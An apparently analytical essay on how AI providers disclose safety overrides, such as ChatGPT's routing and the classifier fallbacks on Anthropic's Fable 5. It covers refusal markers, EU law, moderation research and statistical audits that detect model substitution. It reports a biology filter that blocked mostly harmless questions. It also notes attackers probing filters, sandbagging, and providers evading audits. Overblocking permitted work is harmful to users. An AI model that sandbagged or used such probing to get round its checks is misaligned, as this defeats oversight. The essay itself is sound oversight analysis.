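BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that many experts and users welcomed the safety features, while others felt OpenAI was treating adults like children. The company gave itself 120 days to improve the features. One subscriber quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* complained of "silent overrides" and called the menu for choosing a model "UI theater". Users couldn't turn the routing off, according to dev.ua.

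Naming the active model only when asked is weak disclosure, because the user has to suspect a switch before asking about it. The answer may also be misleading. ChatGPT routes each message separately, so the default model might handle the neutral question "Which model is this?" and truthfully name itself, even if another model had answered the distressed message before it.

### What Claude's users and developers see

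In 2025, a developer whose request to Claude triggered a safety classifier got only a code meaning "refusal". Anthropic told developers to write their own message to the user. Its current guide lists five categories of refusal: cyberattacks, biology, building competing models, extracting Claude's private reasoning, and other harms. Most refusals come with a short explanation, such as that the request could enable cyber harm, but some fit no category and come with no explanation.

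If another model takes over, the response names it, and a marker records which model declined and in what category. In Anthropic's own apps, the notice to users also names the model that answered.

| Override | Existence | Occurrence | Change | Reason | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT routing, September 2025 | Announced for a narrower purpose | If the user asks | Name of the active model, if the user asks | General statement | Users couldn't turn it off |
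| Fable 5's original safeguard, June 2026 | In the system card | Never | Never | General statement | None in practice |
| Fable 5's visible fallback, in apps | Announced | Every time | Name of the new model | General statement | Feedback button |
| Fable 5's refusals, for developers | Documented | Every time | Name of the new model, if there is one | Usually a category | Form |

The developers' version is the most informative, but a developer doesn't have to pass it on to users. If a hotel's chatbot runs on Claude, the hotel's software gets the marker, but guests learn about the switch only if the hotel tells them.

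Software can also fail to detect a switch between models. For about an hour after a fallback, later messages in the same conversation may go straight to the fallback model. The responses have no marker because no model declined those messages, but they do include the name of the model that wrote them. If a classifier interrupts an answer while it is streaming, the original model's name appears at the start of the response and the replacement's name appears only in a later marker. A program that reads only the start will attribute the whole answer to the original model.

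The fallback model's name matters because models differ in more than ability. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks switched on and found slightly worse conduct on several measures, because some of the fallback models are less well aligned, though they are also less able to help with serious harm. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) adds that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model. Someone whose agent is reading untrusted web pages might therefore want to pause it after a switch.

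None of these notices show what Fable 5 would have written. Often the classifier acted before the model produced any text, so there is nothing to show.

Users also have limited ways to appeal. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic says that reports of mistaken flags help it tune its classifiers. That may help later users, but the statement doesn't promise a decision on the flagged request. For professionals, a more practical remedy is to apply for different treatment in advance. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the general version keeps strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for the less restricted version.

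### Rules for the model and rules for the system

Both companies' written rules favor open refusal. Under Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, instead of "deceptively sandbagging its response". Claude doesn't have to give its reasons, but it should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look for help elsewhere.

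OpenAI's Model Spec says that, by default, the assistant should not mislead users. Misleading includes deliberately withholding information that would materially change what the user believes. Presenting a weakened answer as the model's best work would seem to break this rule, while openly refusing would not.

These documents mostly describe how the model should behave, but an override can come from the software around it. A model could follow its constitution perfectly while a classifier and a steering vector made its answers worse. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, written in response to the Fable 5 case, argues that this gap makes rules for models much less reassuring. A company could train an impartial model and then, without retraining it, make it favor one political party whenever a classifier detected a certain group of users. Such a change would be quick to introduce and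 withdraw, and easier to hide than changing the training targets. Governments might also press companies to make such changes, as they have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain speech.

Forethought proposes two voluntary measures. The first is a pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers under certain conditions. Employees who discovered a violation would then have good grounds to report it publicly. The second is a "system spec" describing how the whole deployed system behaves, including its classifiers, routers and fallbacks. A company could also simply declare that its existing rules for the model apply to the whole system.

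A pledge against "undisclosed" interventions might have allowed Fable 5's original safeguard, because Anthropic had disclosed that it existed. Forethought partly deals with this by asking for prominent disclosure, not a passage in a little-known section of a system card. But a company could prominently announce a silent filter and still never tell anyone when the filter acted. A stronger pledge would be to tell the affected user about each intervention.

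A system spec would be more useful if it were specific enough for someone to find a violation. "We may route sensitive conversations to other models" would cover almost anything OpenAI did in September 2025. A sentence naming the topics, the possible replacement models and the notice shown to users would have made clear whether rerouting applied only to acute distress or to any emotional subject.

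GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* suggests how companies could report on such promises. Companies would publish test results for the behavior their specs describe, keep reporting after release, and record significant violations. They would also say who is responsible for compliance and whether employees can report serious breaches. If these reports covered the complete system, they could include how often each filter acted and how often it was wrong. Forethought expects outside verification to eventually replace voluntary promises, but until then it considers both its pledge and existing model specs rather weak protection.

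### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act contains a detailed duty to explain overrides, but it was written for platforms that host what users post. Under Article 17, a hosting service that restricts a user's content because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms must send that user a statement of reasons. The statement has to cover:

- what the restriction is and, where relevant, how long it lasts
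- the facts behind the decision
- whether the service used automated tools
- the law or contract term it relied on
- how the user can challenge the decision

The duty also applies when a service makes a post less visible without removing it, so a platform can't demote someone's posts without telling them. Undisclosed demotion is the closest legal parallel to silently weakening an AI's answer. Larger platforms must also accept complaints for at least six months after a decision, and can't resolve them using only automated tools.

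These rules probably don't apply to an ordinary chatbot answer, because they protect information that a user provides, and the answer is generated by the chatbot's provider. Article 17 may well apply when a company takes down a custom chatbot that a user has published on its platform, but probably not when the company rewrites a private answer to that user. The Act separately requires online intermediaries to describe their moderation tools in their terms, but whether a chatbot counts as an intermediary is debatable, particularly when it also searches the web.

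Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires chatbot providers to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It doesn't require them to say which model answered or whether a filter changed the answer. The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. That information should arguably include any safeguard that reduces a capability, but providers would have to disclose only that the safeguard exists, and only to those companies.

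The Act gives people more protection when a system is high-risk. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask the organization that made it to explain the AI system's role, and Article 14's rules on human oversight protect the system's operators. Neither protection covers someone who gets a weaker answer about chip design. European law therefore requires a better explanation for a demoted post than for a degraded chatbot answer.

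### Whether explanations help

The best evidence comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators remove posts and sometimes explain why. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analyzed a sample of 32 million posts. Users who got an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed, and explanations from human moderators worked no better than those from bots. The bot result is encouraging for AI providers, which can't have a person explain every flag. But the researchers didn't assign explanations at random, and communities that explain their removals may differ in other ways, such as having clearer rules.

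A related survey of 907 Reddit users whose posts had been removed found that those who got an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair and to say they would post again. Satisfaction alone is a poor test of an explanation, since Zheng and colleagues found that people also react well to vague answers that conceal a refusal. Together, these results suggest that people prefer an explained override to an unexplained one, but might prefer not to notice the override at all.

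*Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms in 2,190 online science discussions* (Matias, 2019) gives stronger evidence about announcing rules in advance. In this experiment, randomly chosen discussions displayed the community's rules at the top. Newcomers there were about 8 percentage points more likely to follow the rules, and newcomer participation rose by 70% on average. The notices disclosed that rules existed, and did so before anyone had broken one.

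The comparison with chatbots has limits. A Reddit user whose post broke a rule can learn the rule and write a better post, but when a classifier wrongly flags an innocent biology question, the user has no mistake to correct. An explanation then helps mainly by showing the user that rewording the question or using another model might work. It can also show everyone how often the filter is wrong.

Fable 5's biology filter shows how this can happen. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and expected many false positives. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the blocking became a running joke, with one observer saying that the model still refused to explain how babies are made. Some users reported that harmless requests stopped a session halfway through a task.

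On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. It had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. It then checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful requests and dual-use research, which could serve either medicine or weapons.

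This allows a rough estimate of how inaccurate the old filter was. Suppose 1,000 requests triggered the old filter and 150 of them trigger the new one. If the new filter still catches every request the old one was right to catch, the old one was right about at most 150 of the 1,000, so at least 85% of the old fallbacks were unnecessary. The true share could be somewhat lower, since "generally" allows for a few new misses.

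The visible notices made the problem public and let users see whether the new filter was better. It's unclear how much they contributed to the improvement, because Anthropic had planned to narrow the filter from the start and doesn't say how much the complaints influenced the change.

### Testing which model is answering

All these disclosures depend on the provider's honesty. A response that names Fable 5 proves only that the provider's software wrote that name. The simplest way for outsiders to check is to repeat an old test. According to paddo, when users complained in July 2026 that Fable 5 had become less capable, an outside benchmarking group reran its tests and found within a day that the model's weights hadn't changed. A classifier was handing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

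Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for open models, whose weights anyone can download. The auditor sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several answers from each. Individual answers vary randomly, so the test compares the two collections as a whole. Let *k* measure how similar two answers are, for example by counting the positions where they have the same character. If *x* and *x*′ are answers from the trusted copy, and *y* and *y*′ are answers from the provider, the test calculates

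*D* = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

If both collections come from the same model, answers are as similar across the collections as within them, and *D* is close to zero. The auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two collections and recalculates *D* to find out how large it could be by chance. When the researchers tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights. A provider may have compressed the model to save money or set it up incorrectly, so a difference doesn't prove bad faith.

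The test works much worse when a provider changes only some of its answers. If a share *s* of answers comes from a different model, *D* shrinks to *s*² times its full value. At a share of 1%, the auditor needs roughly 10,000 times as many answers to detect the substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), by Cai, Shi and colleagues, similarly found that text-only tests perform poorly when a provider mixes in substitute answers at random or uses a slightly compressed copy of the right model.

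Conditional overrides are even harder to detect, because an auditor's prompts may never trigger them. If a safeguard affects 0.03% of requests, an auditor who samples ordinary traffic needs about 10,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including one affected request, and that one weakened answer would be hard to notice among the rest. An auditor who knows the safeguard's subject can trigger it far more often by sending only prompts about that subject. Disclosing that a safeguard exists therefore also helps outsiders check when it acts.

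Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model such as Fable 5 to compare it with. They can compare today's answers with last month's, but a difference could come from an announced update. A dishonest provider could also recognize an auditor's account and give it the full model.

Cai and colleagues consider a stronger alternative, secure hardware that can certify which program ran. The certificate would have to cover the classifiers, prompts and steering vectors as well as the weights, because a steered model still has the weights its provider promised. Someone would first need to write a system spec that lists what the whole system is supposed to contain.

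### Clutter, probing and worry

Some overrides are too frequent or too small for a notice each time. The safety filter AutoSafe adjusts nearly every movement a robot makes, and an activation cap may slightly alter a sizable share of normal answers. Users who saw a notice with every sentence would soon stop reading the notices, as Anthropic's testers seem to have done with permission requests. A provider could save notices for overrides that might change what the user does next, and record the rest in a log the user can open. A small label under each answer is enough to show a switch of models without interrupting anyone.

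Notices also help attackers, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for hiding the safeguard. But even an ordinary refusal reveals that an attempt failed, and most providers accept that. Adding the category "cyber" to the refusal gives an attacker asking for malware almost no new information. The classifier's exact score would be much more useful, because it would show which of several failed attempts came closest to passing. A provider can therefore give everyone the category and keep the score to itself.

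The Digital Services Act exempts platforms from giving a statement of reasons when they restrict deceptive commercial content posted in bulk. An AI provider could likewise stop explaining its refusals to an account that has clearly been probing its filters, but evidence about one account doesn't justify hiding overrides from everyone else.

A notice can also worry people. A patient who asks about a blood test and reads that the request could enable biological harm may feel accused, or wonder who else will see the flag. Someone in distress could feel rejected by a message saying they have been moved to a safety model. Better wording would solve part of this. "A different model answered this question" discloses the switch without suggesting that the user did anything wrong, and a link can explain why it happened. For the patient, the notice could add that the filter often flags harmless medical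 questions, as was certainly true of Fable 5 until August 2026.
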